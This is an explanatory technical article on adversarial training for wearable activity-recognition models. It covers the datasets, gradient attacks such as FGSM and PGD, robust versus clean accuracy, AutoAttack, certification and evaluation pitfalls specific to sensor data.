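# Adversarial training for wearable activity recognition: robustness gained and clean accuracy lost

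## What is adversarial training, and how does it apply to activity recognition?

Human activity recognition (HAR) is the task of inferring what a person is doing, such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs, from sensor data. In wearable HAR, the data come from motion sensors in a phone, watch or other device on the body. Fitness trackers, health monitoring and interfaces that respond to movement use the results. The model that makes the inference is usually a neural network, which has many adjustable numbers, called weights, that developers fit to labelled recordings.

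Such a network can classify almost every ordinary recording correctly and still fail when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to the data. Adversarial training defends against this by repeatedly attacking the model during training and fitting it to the attacked recordings with their correct labels. This makes the model harder to fool, but often less accurate on unaltered recordings. *Adar* (2019), the first wearable study to try it, found both effects.

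### From movement to a label

Most wearable systems read an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains an accelerometer to measure acceleration and a gyroscope to measure speed of rotation, each along three axes. Some units add a magnetometer. *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) represents a stretch of readings as a table with T rows, one per moment, and D columns, one per channel. With an accelerometer and a gyroscope, D is 6.

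For example, a phone worn at the waist might record all six channels 50 times a second while its owner walks. Software first filters out noise. It then separates gravity from the body's own motion, because an accelerometer registers both. Gravity changes slowly, so a filter that keeps only slow changes isolates it, and the remainder is movement. The software then cuts the stream into windows of 2.56 seconds, each overlapping the previous one by half. Each window holds 128 readings per channel, or 768 numbers in all. The model takes one window as input and outputs one activity.

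The gravity component helps distinguish sitting from standing. Kwapisz, Weiss and Moore (2010), in *Activity Recognition using Cell Phone Accelerometers*, found that both give nearly flat signals but differ in how gravity divides among the three axes, which depends on the phone's orientation. When someone walks with the phone in a trouser pocket, the vertical axis peaks about every half second, so a 2.56-second window catches around five peaks.

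There are two common ways to assign a label to a window. In the older one, a program computes summary statistics, called features, from each window, such as the mean and standard deviation of a channel or the strength of its various frequencies. A classifier then takes these features as input. It can be a dense network, in which every unit computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The last layer produces a score for each activity, and the activity with the highest score becomes the label.

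The newer approach feeds the 768 raw numbers directly to a convolutional neural network (CNN) instead of computing statistics from them first. The CNN slides short filters along the time axis, so a filter that responds to a footfall does so wherever the footfall occurs in the window. Training fits the features and the classifier together, as Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2024) explain in *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*. *Adar* used both approaches on the same recordings, feeding computed features to a dense network and raw windows to a CNN.

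The choice of route also determines what an attacker can alter. An attack in the feature domain changes the computed statistics, while an attack in the signal domain changes the sensor readings themselves. Feature-domain attacks are more artificial because they can produce combinations of features that no real movement could. For example, the square of any channel's root mean square equals the square of its mean plus the square of its standard deviation, and an attack that changes these three features independently will usually break this equation.

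### HAPT and WISDM

Studies of robustness in wearable activity recognition repeatedly use two public datasets, HAPT and WISDM. HAPT (Human Activities and Postural Transitions) is officially described in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Smartphone-Based Recognition of Human Activities and Postural Transitions* (2015). WISDM is named after the Wireless Sensor Data Mining group at Fordham University, where Kwapisz and colleagues collected it. The WISDM Lab distributes the data.

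| | HAPT | WISDM |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30 volunteers, aged 19 to 48 | 29 in the 2010 paper; 36 user numbers in the public release |
| Device | Samsung Galaxy S II at the waist | Android phone in a front trouser pocket |
| Sensors | Accelerometer and gyroscope (6 channels) | Accelerometer only (3 channels) |
| Sampling rate | 50 readings a second | 20 readings a second |
| Usual window | 2.56 seconds (128 readings), half overlapping | 10 seconds (200 readings) |
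| Activities | Standing, sitting, lying, walking, walking upstairs, walking downstairs, and six transitions such as sit-to-stand | Walking, jogging, upstairs, downstairs, sitting, standing |
| Computed features | 561, scaled to lie between −1 and 1 | 43 |

Both datasets are small. HAPT has 10,929 windows, and WISDM has roughly 1.1 million readings, or about 15 hours of movement. HAPT's standard split puts 70% of the volunteers in the training set and the other 30% in the test set, so its test score measures performance on people the model wasn't trained on. In WISDM, walking makes up 38% of the windows and standing under 5%, so a model that always output "walking" would score 38%.

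Some activities are also harder for a model to tell apart than others. Kwapisz and colleagues' neural network recognised 98% of jogging windows but only 62% of windows for climbing stairs and 44% for descending them, largely because it mixed up the two stair activities. An attacker presumably needs less effort to make a model confuse those two than to make it mistake jogging for sitting.

The name "WISDM" can refer to more than one dataset. The WISDM Lab also distributes Actitracker, a separate dataset of everyday use, and Weiss (2019) released another in *WISDM Smartphone and Smartwatch Activity and Biometrics Dataset*. Two results on the same dataset may also concern inputs of different sizes. For example, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, used HAPT windows of 200 readings, which last 4 seconds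 at 50 readings a second, but other studies of HAPT may use a different length.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

Let x be a window (or its features), y its correct label and δ the change an attacker adds. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if the model gives it a label other than y and δ stays within a stated limit ε, called the perturbation budget. Without this limit, an attacker could defeat any classifier by replacing a recording of walking with a recording of sitting.

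The budget limits the size of δ, which the literature mostly measures with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can rank the same attacks differently. Suppose an attacker shifts each of the 768 numbers in a HAPT window by 0.1. The l-infinity size is 0.1 and the l2 size is about 2.8. If the attacker instead shifts only one number, by 2.8, the l2 size is about the same but the l-infinity size is 28 times as large. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, doubt that norms of this kind suit movement signals at all.

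How large a change ε allows depends on the units of the data. HAPT's features run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.1 is a twentieth of the range. HAPT's raw accelerations are in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity, so 0.1 is close to 1 metre per second squared. In a dataset that records metres per second squared directly, 0.1 is about a tenth as large a change. A single ε for raw accelerometer and gyroscope channels sets the same numerical limit for two different physical quantities, unless the developer has first put them on a common scale.

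An attack also has a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, as Sah and Ghasemzadeh define it, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Such attackers usually build adversarial examples against a different model and hope that they transfer to the target model. Belkhouja and Doppa's black-box attacker cannot even query the model. In both settings, an attacker may aim for one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted one).

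### A small case by hand

A linear classifier with three inputs shows why small input changes can have a large effect. In this example, the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the input is (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), so the score is the weighted sum 1 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6. A positive score means "walking" and a negative score means "standing". The person is walking.

The attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.2 and wants to lower the score. The most effective attack lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.2 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.2, which gives (0.3, 0.8, 0.2). The three changes lower the score by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The total is 0.7, which is 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights, 3.5. The score drops from 0.6 to −0.1, and the output becomes "standing". Any ε above 0.6 / 3.5, or about 0.17, would have been enough to change the output.

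Random noise of the same size is much less likely to flip the answer, because only one of the eight possible combinations of directions for the three changes does so. The choice of norm also matters. If 0.2 were an l2 budget, the largest possible fall would be 0.2 times the l2 length of the weights, about 0.46, and the classifier would still output "walking".

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an attacker's total effect on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input changes any more than before. With 768 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.1, an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.01 can shift the score by 0.77. Random changes of plus or minus 0.01 mostly cancel, and typically shift it by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable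 for much the same reason, because their designers make them behave fairly linearly so that they are easy to train.

### FGSM and PGD

For a neural network nobody can read the best attack off the weights, but calculus supplies an approximation. The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that measures how badly the model with weights θ does on input x when the right label is y. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry for every input number and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the signs of those entries and takes one step of full size:

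x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For the linear classifier, this is exactly the attack worked out above. It can fail on a neural network because the gradient describes the loss only close to x and may point in a different direction slightly farther away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

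Here α is the step size and Π is projection, which brings the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an l-infinity budget, projection clips every number to within ε of its original value. PGD normally begins at a random point inside the budget. Sah and Ghasemzadeh use the basic iterative method, which is similar but begins at x itself. When plotted as an acceleration signal, *Adar*'s FGSM examples look like the clean signal with noise of size ε added, while the iterative examples follow the clean signal's shape more closely.

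In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how close PGD comes to the worst change the budget allows. They used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs of objects), and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar values of the loss, which suggests that an attacker who relies on gradients will seldom do much better. There could still be a rare, far more damaging change that gradients fail to find.

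The same paper shows how much the attacks differ in strength. An adversarially trained CIFAR10 network classified 56% of images correctly under FGSM, 50% under 7-step PGD and 46% under 20-step PGD, all white-box attacks with the same budget. It classified 64% correctly when the attacker built the 7-step examples against a separately trained copy of the network. PGD is still in regular use. Outside wearables, for example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) ran it for 20 steps from random starting points, with three restarts, and kept the worst result for each input. Under this attack, a model with ordinary training classified none of 10,000 inputs correctly.

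### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training data. Mądry and colleagues replaced that loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ]

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model against that attack. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) formulates the same problem for time series and allows distances other than l2 and l-infinity. If training brought the maximum loss close to zero for every input, no permitted change could fool the model on those inputs. In practice, PGD only approximates this maximum, so the guarantee is correspondingly weaker.

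In each training step, the program draws a batch of labeled windows of sensor data. Holding the weights fixed, it moves each window to a random point within the budget and runs several PGD steps to raise its loss. It then computes the loss on the attacked windows, still with the original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Each batch needs new attacked windows because the previous ones exploited weights that have now changed. A fixed set of adversarial examples made at the start would become outdated for the same reason.

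It isn't obvious that this procedure solves the min-max problem, because each adjustment ignores how the attacker would respond to the new weights. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. By this theorem, reducing the loss at the attacked input also reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network under PGD. Their evidence that the method still works is that the loss on attacked images fell steadily throughout training.

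The linear classifier can take such a step too. When the right answer is "walking", a standard loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)). This is 0.44 on the clean input and 0.74 on the attacked one, so the attacked input produces a larger correction. One step of gradient descent on the attacked input, with a step size of 1, changes the weights from (2, −1, 0.5) to about (2.16, −0.58, 0.60). This reduces the sum of their absolute values from 3.5 to 3.34, so an attacker can do less damage. Under a new attack with ε = 0.2, the score is 0.30, and the classifier correctly answers "walking". The same step on the clean input would also have corrected the answer under attack, with a score of 0.15, but it would have raised the sum to 3.61 and made the classifier more sensitive to attack.

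Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps per image for CIFAR10 and 40 for MNIST, which multiplies the computation by roughly 8 and 41. This is less of a problem for HAR, where a dataset may hold five or ten thousand windows. The extra work is also limited to training, so a watch that runs the finished network does no more computation than before.

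Training on FGSM examples takes less computation than training on PGD examples, but still about twice as much as ordinary training. On images with a large perturbation budget, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way fitted the peculiarities of FGSM and had no resistance to PGD. Training on random noise protects much less than adversarial training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on randomly perturbed images, the classifiers still got 86% to 90% of FGSM examples wrong. Adversarial training reduced the error rate for the same kind of network from 89% to 18%.

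The recipe has a further choice in it, which papers don't always spell out. Mądry and colleagues replaced every training input with its attacked version. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed the two, and minimised

α · (loss on the clean input) + (1 − α) · (loss on the attacked input)

with α = 0.5. (This α is a weighting and has nothing to do with PGD's step size.) At α = 1 the formula is ordinary training, and at α = 0 it is training on attacked inputs alone. Intermediate values let the developer decide how much weight clean data should get, so two models that have both had "adversarial training" at the same ε may have pursued rather different goals.

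### The other "adversarial training"

Many HAR papers use "adversarial training" for a technique that helps a model work on new people and involves no attack on the input. People walk differently, so a model fitted to its training volunteers may do badly on somebody new. One remedy is to train a second network, a discriminator, to identify the wearer from the main network's internal features, while training the main network to produce features that prevent this.

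*Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example. A discriminator receives the features of two windows of the same activity and judges whether they come from one person or two. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the feature extractor so that the discriminator mistakes pairs from two people for pairs from one. While the feature extractor changes, a classifier keeps the features useful for recognising the activity. The method does not perturb the sensor readings, so it has no perturbation limit ε.

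"Adversarial training" can mean training a model against a search for harmful changes to its input, or against a second network with its own weights. The shared name is understandable because both techniques set two objectives against each other. The second usage is well established. Iwasawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Issues Regarding the Application of DNNs to Activity-Recognition using Wearables*, proposed this kind of training as a countermeasure to privacy problems. Aggarwal et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Unsupervised Representation Learning for Activity Time-Series*, used it to make features less dependent on the person. Cai and colleagues also use the phrase in this sense in their survey.

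Confusing the different meanings of "adversarial training" would give a badly distorted picture of how robustness affects accuracy. When Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues tested each model on a person absent from its training data, their method reached 87% accuracy on the PAMAP2 dataset, compared with 80% for the best earlier method in their comparison. The experiment measured how well a model handles new people, but it included no attacks, so it can't show whether the model is robust. A reader who mistook the method for adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues might wrongly conclude that it makes wearable models both more robust and more accurate.

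## How are robustness and clean accuracy measured?

Researchers measure the effect of adversarial training by testing a model on the same recordings with and without an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test windows that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each window within the budget ε. The two figures are comparable only if they come from the same trained model and the same test windows. Researchers should also report the threat model, attack and ε used to measure robust accuracy, because changing any of them can change the result.

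Suppose a model correctly classifies 950 of the 1,000 windows in a test set, for a clean accuracy of 95%. An attack then makes it misclassify 475 of those 950. The model still gets 475 windows right, so its robust accuracy is 47.5%. The attack success rate is usually the share of correctly classified windows that the attack causes the model to misclassify, here 475 of 950, or 50%. The 50 windows that the model got wrong before the attack lower its robust accuracy but aren't counted in the attack success rate.

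Definitions of attack success vary. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers, divides the number of windows that the model misclassifies under attack by the total number in the test set, which gives an attack success rate of 52.5%. Attack success and robust accuracy add up to 100% only under this definition.

An inaccurate model can also have a low attack success rate. If a model classifies 600 of the 1,000 windows correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those, attack success is 10% and robust accuracy is 54%. If a second model classifies 950 correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 190 of those, attack success is 20% but robust accuracy is 76%. The second model is much more accurate both with and without an attack, even though its attack success rate is twice as high.

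Measuring the effect of adversarial training takes four numbers, the clean and robust accuracy of both the ordinary model and the adversarially trained one. If the adversarially trained version of the first model gets 900 windows right without an attack and 700 under the same attack, the training has lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and raised robust accuracy by 22.5 points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that image papers seldom include the ordinary model's result. Without it, a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered it by 2 points or 10.

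### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Worst-case accuracy is the share of windows that the model classifies correctly under every change the budget permits. Nobody can try every change to a window's 768 numbers, so experimenters use the strongest attack they have. If the attack causes a misclassification, an adversarial example exists, but one may also exist when the attack fails. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

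Evaluators can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting a window as robust only if all of them fail. In the example above, a second attack might flip 400 windows, including 90 that survived the first. Although this attack is weaker than the first, adding it lowers robust accuracy from 47.5% to 38.5%.

A weak attack such as FGSM, used alone, can make a vulnerable model look robust. In *STAR-RL*, Kurniawan (2026) attacked an ordinary recurrent network trained on MHEALTH, a dataset from ten volunteers wearing sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle. The network reached 94.2% clean accuracy on 12 activities. On 500 test windows, FGSM succeeded 6.00% of the time and PGD 88.60%.

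Those two percentages make the contrast look clearer than it is. Kurniawan counted an attack as successful only if it produced one chosen wrong activity, so a window that FGSM pushed into any other wrong activity counted as a failed attack. Robust accuracy under FGSM could therefore be much lower than the 6.00% success rate implies. FGSM also did far more damage in *Adar*.

The two attacks may have had different budgets as well. Each MHEALTH window has 500 time steps and 23 channels, or 11,500 numbers, and FGSM normally changes all of them by ε. The average l2 size of FGSM's changes, 32.17, implies an ε of about 0.3, although the paper lists a setting of 0.8. PGD's successful changes had a smaller average l2 size, 19.74, so a larger overall change can't explain its success. But PGD may have been allowed to change individual readings by more than FGSM did.

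### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD can also fail badly because it relies on the model's gradient. In some models, the gradient gives an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples are close by, a problem called gradient masking.

PGD can fail just because a model's scores are large. Suppose a network gives a window of sensor data a score of 200 for "walking" and 0 for "standing". The standard loss is ln(1 + e^(−200)), or about 10^(−87), which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, so it is stored as zero. The gradient is then also zero, and because PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, it leaves the input unchanged. Dividing every score by 100 doesn't change which score is highest for any input, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the loss on this window is now 0.13 and the gradient is no longer zero, so PGD can change the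 input.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a published defence for CIFAR10 images when the model's scores were left at their original scale, so the PGD attack had little effect. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate.

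Some results suggest gradient masking. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so if the black-box attack does more damage, the white-box attack isn't working properly. An attack also isn't working properly if accuracy stays high at an ε large enough to turn a recording of walking into a recording of sitting.

Other defences need an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs against that particular defence. For example, a wearable system might reject any window in which the accelerometer and gyroscope disagree about the movement. Ordinary PGD ignores this check, so the system may reject most of its examples and look safe. An adaptive attacker would instead maximise a sum of two terms, one for causing a wrong label and one for keeping the sensors consistent, with λ setting their relative weight. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning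 Systems* recommends attacks of this form against detectors. The main drawback is the work of designing a new attack for each defence, and a poorly designed attack still makes the defence look better than it is.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for each model. It combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. These two begin with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving, and then continue from the best point so far.

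One of these versions uses the standard loss. The other uses a ratio of score differences, where z_y is the score of the correct label:

−(z_y − highest score among the other labels) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Dividing all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the scale of the scores can't mask its gradient. AutoAttack runs a variant that targets specific wrong labels. Its other components are FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, a black-box search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. A defence that works against one component may still fail against another.

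The attack's loss function affected measured robustness more than its step size did. Across 43 image models, PGD with a well-chosen fixed step size and the standard loss gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Automatic step sizes lowered this to 54.00%, and combining them with the ratio loss lowered it to 48.53%. An evaluator could therefore run PGD competently and still overstate robustness by about six points on average.

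Croce and Hein then ran all of AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two models, and more than 10 points lower for 13. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes AutoAttack as the most reliable evaluation to date. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence, but its result is still an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy.

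Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image models. Each track has a fixed dataset, norm and ε. The main CIFAR10 track allows an l-infinity change of 8/255, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. To keep the standard attack meaningful, the leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each classification. It also accepts outside adaptive attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard lists each defence's AutoAttack result beside its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

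RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* includes an early version of the leaderboard, from 2020. In that version, an ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. A defence published at a leading conference that year has 93.79% and 0.26%, so it was barely more robust than the ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training has 87.14% and 44.04%. They had measured 46% robust accuracy with 20-step PGD, so their own test had overstated its robustness only slightly.

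Image models have improved since then. In July 2026, Bunzel reported that the most robust CIFAR10 model on RobustBench had 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs tested at an ε of 4/255, the best figures were 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR10, at an ε of 8/255, for a model without adversarial training. That model is randomized, so its evaluators used a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random draws. The result isn't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

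The clean accuracy these image models appear to have lost depends on which ordinary models they are compared with. Bunzel collected 186 robust models from RobustBench and calculated the gap in two main ways. The 98 models on the main CIFAR10 track were on average 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary model of any design, but only 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. For ImageNet, the gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. The smaller figures are closer to the effect of adversarial training itself, although about half of the matches across all tracks used a similar rather than identical architecture. A wearable study can avoid this mismatch by training the same architecture with and without adversarial training on the same recordings, which takes little computing time on datasets of this size.

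### Ways of showing the trade-off

Even after a sound evaluation, the choice of summary can decide which model looks better. Take two invented models, A with ordinary training and B with adversarial training, and suppose a strong attack gives these accuracies at four budgets:

| | ε = 0 (clean) | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| Model B | 88% | 74% | 56% | 35% |

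Papers usually report clean accuracy and robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget, such as 95% and 30% for A against 88% and 56% for B at ε = 0.10. This is easy to read but omits results at every other budget. Compared with A, B loses 7 points of clean accuracy and gains 26 points of robust accuracy at ε = 0.10, but only 4 at ε = 0.05.

A curve of accuracy against budget shows both facts, and also that A is better up to an ε of about 0.03. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, an evaluation of image defences, uses such curves along with curves of accuracy against attack strength. The second kind helps expose a weak attack. If accuracy is still falling when the evaluator adds more PGD steps, the attack was not yet at full strength. Neither curve shows which activities the model misclassifies, and every point on them is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

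Some researchers summarize the budget curve by the area under it, which gives an average accuracy when divided by the width of the budget range. From 0 to 0.15, A averages about 50% and B about 64%, but from 0 to 0.05, A averages 82.5% and B 81%. The ranking therefore depends on the largest budget the evaluator includes. The area also gives every budget in the range equal weight, including any that no attacker would use.

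Developers can compare training methods by plotting a frontier. They train several models with different values of ε, or different weights on clean data, and plot each model's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy. The frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures. It helps to distinguish a better method, which moves the whole frontier outwards, from a different setting of the old method, which only moves along it. But a frontier applies to one attack and one budget, and training several models multiplies the training time. Neighbouring models may also differ by a point just because they started from different random weights, so each setting needs several training runs.

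Combining clean and robust accuracy into one score hides the most information. The average of clean accuracy and robust accuracy at ε = 0.10 is 62.5% for model A and 72% for model B. A third model with 80% clean and 64% robust accuracy would also average 72%, but it would misclassify 20% of unaltered windows, compared with 12% for B. A plain average makes sense only if half of all windows are under attack, which seems very unlikely for a step counter. Bunzel keeps the two measurements separate because the trade-off has two dimensions.

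### Certified accuracy

Certification gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test windows that the model classifies correctly and whose predicted label provably stays the same under any perturbation of size r or less. If a model has 40% certified accuracy and the strongest attack tried at the same radius reduces its accuracy to 55%, its worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

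The most common method is randomised smoothing. The program makes many copies of a window, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and outputs the most frequent label. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of that label and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. No change with an l2 size below

r = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can then alter the output. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, r is about 0.64. That sounds generous, but if an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 768 numbers in a HAPT window, it comes to about 0.023 each. The program estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds at a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

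More noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes but also makes the windows harder to classify. For one smoothing method on the UCR archive, a general collection of time series, *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* reports a certified accuracy of 65% to 75% at r = 0.5 and a clean-accuracy loss of 15% to 25%. A low certified accuracy doesn't prove that a model is fragile, since the proof may underestimate its robustness. Smoothing also runs the network many times per window, which is demanding for a watch. Belkhouja and Doppa's certificates for time series use statistics of the signal instead.

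### Units, people and activities in wearable tests

All these measures came from image research. Unlike image datasets, wearable datasets do not have a single scale for all their values or thousands of unrelated test examples.

Many HAR programs standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The perturbation budget ε is then measured in standard deviations, so the physical change it allows differs between channels. If an accelerometer axis has a standard deviation of 4 metres per second squared and a gyroscope axis has one of 1.5 radians per second, an ε of 0.1 allows changes of up to 0.4 metres per second squared and 0.15 radians per second. If a paper reports only ε = 0.1, readers cannot tell whether the change is smaller than sensor noise or as large as the signal from a footstep.

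Shared budgets would help, and the 2026 survey proposes some for standardised inertial data, with l-infinity levels from 0.01 to 0.1 and l2 levels from 0.1 to 1.0. The two scales don't match well, since changing all 768 numbers in a HAPT window by 0.1 gives an l2 size of about 2.8, nearly three times the top l2 level. Kurniawan used FGSM at an apparent ε of 0.3, three times the top l-infinity level. The survey also proposes standardising each person's data separately, but the same ε would then allow a larger physical change for someone who moves vigorously than for someone who shuffles.

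Even when the attack budget is set in physical units, an attacker may not be able to produce the change. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) studied systems that recognise activities from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals, and found that attacks succeeded far less often when they were restricted to changes consistent with the physics of the signal. For body-worn inertial sensors, the survey found no physically validated attacks. A wearable's robust accuracy under an unrestricted digital attack may therefore be well below its accuracy under a physical one.

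The way researchers divide the data affects clean accuracy as much as many defences do. Neighbouring HAPT windows share 64 of their 128 readings. If researchers assign windows to the training and test sets at random, many test windows will share half their readings with a training window, and the rest will come from people whose data the model trained on. Earlier work cited in *HARENA* (Burzer, King and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping such shared data out of the test set lowers accuracy by ten points on average.

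Burzer and colleagues isolated the effect of testing on new people. They trained 19 kinds of model on 29 wearable datasets, removed all readings shared between training and test data, and compared performance on unused windows from the training volunteers with performance on other volunteers. The drop ranged from 3.9 points on UCI-HAR, an earlier version of HAPT, to 50.5 on the phone recordings in the 2019 WISDM dataset, with a median of 15.0 across datasets. A study that splits its data by window may therefore report a higher clean accuracy than new wearers would get. It may also misstate how much clean accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because testing on familiar people may not raise the accuracy of the standard and adversarially trained models equally.

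Splitting data by person often leaves few people to test on; HAPT's standard test set has nine. Thousands of windows don't make up for this, because windows from one person resemble one another. Kurniawan split MHEALTH by person, but tested on only one volunteer. The 10-second windows began one second apart, so consecutive windows shared 90% of their readings, although the paper calls them non-overlapping. Judging by HARENA's window counts, each MHEALTH volunteer has about 11 minutes of labelled movement. Five hundred of Kurniawan's windows would total 83 minutes, so each reading appears in seven or eight of them on average.

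When a study has few volunteers, rotating which ones are used for testing makes better use of their data. HARENA divides the volunteers in each dataset into at most ten groups and tests on each group once, after training on the others. To measure the trade-off, researchers can also calculate the difference in accuracy between the ordinary and the adversarially trained model for each person, and how much that difference varies. If a person's activities are hard for one model to classify, they are probably hard for the other too, so these differences should vary less between people than the accuracies do.

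Accuracy can hide a serious failure when some activities are much rarer than others. In HARENA's version of HAPT, with 3-second windows, the most common activity has 104 times as many windows as the rarest, mainly because transitions such as sit-to-stand are brief. If 20 of 1,000 test windows show such a transition and an attack changes all 20 predictions from correct to wrong, robust accuracy falls by only 2 points. HARENA therefore uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all activities with equal weight. An activity's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of windows given that label that show the activity) and recall (the share of windows showing the activity that get the label).

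Attacks succeed more often on some activities than on others. The strongest attack in Kurniawan's study succeeded on about 60% of stair-climbing windows, but on more than 95% of windows for most other activities. A fall detector could have good average accuracy under attack and still miss every attacked fall, so studies should report results for each activity alongside the average.

### Is there a RobustBench for wearables?

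HARENA is the closest thing to a shared leaderboard for small wearable models, but it includes no attacks and so doesn't test adversarial robustness. Its protocol measures macro-F1 on unseen people and the resources each model uses on a phone, a watch and a microcontroller. Burzer and colleagues mention RobustBench only as an example of an actively maintained leaderboard.

Their results still matter for comparing defences. When they ranked models on two randomly chosen datasets, the rankings had a median Kendall's τ of only 0.21. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, so a τ of 0.21 means that about 60% of pairs were in the same order on both datasets, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings of defences based on HAPT and WISDM alone could be just as unstable.

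AutoAttack needs some changes before it can run on wearable data. Its usual image version keeps every value between 0 and 1, but standardised sensor readings are often negative. Its targeted attacks target nine wrong labels per input, but a dataset with six activities has only five.

*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes a version of AutoAttack for signals, called Temporal AutoAttack. It would adapt AutoAttack's four components to sequences, for example by requiring smooth changes. For inertial sensors, it would add attacks constrained by the sensors' measuring range, the relation between accelerometer and gyroscope, and rigid-body mechanics. Evaluators would report clean accuracy, the drop from an undefended baseline, robust accuracy and the success of adaptive attacks, all with 95% confidence intervals. The survey's wider benchmark plan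 splits data by person and includes at least three training runs.

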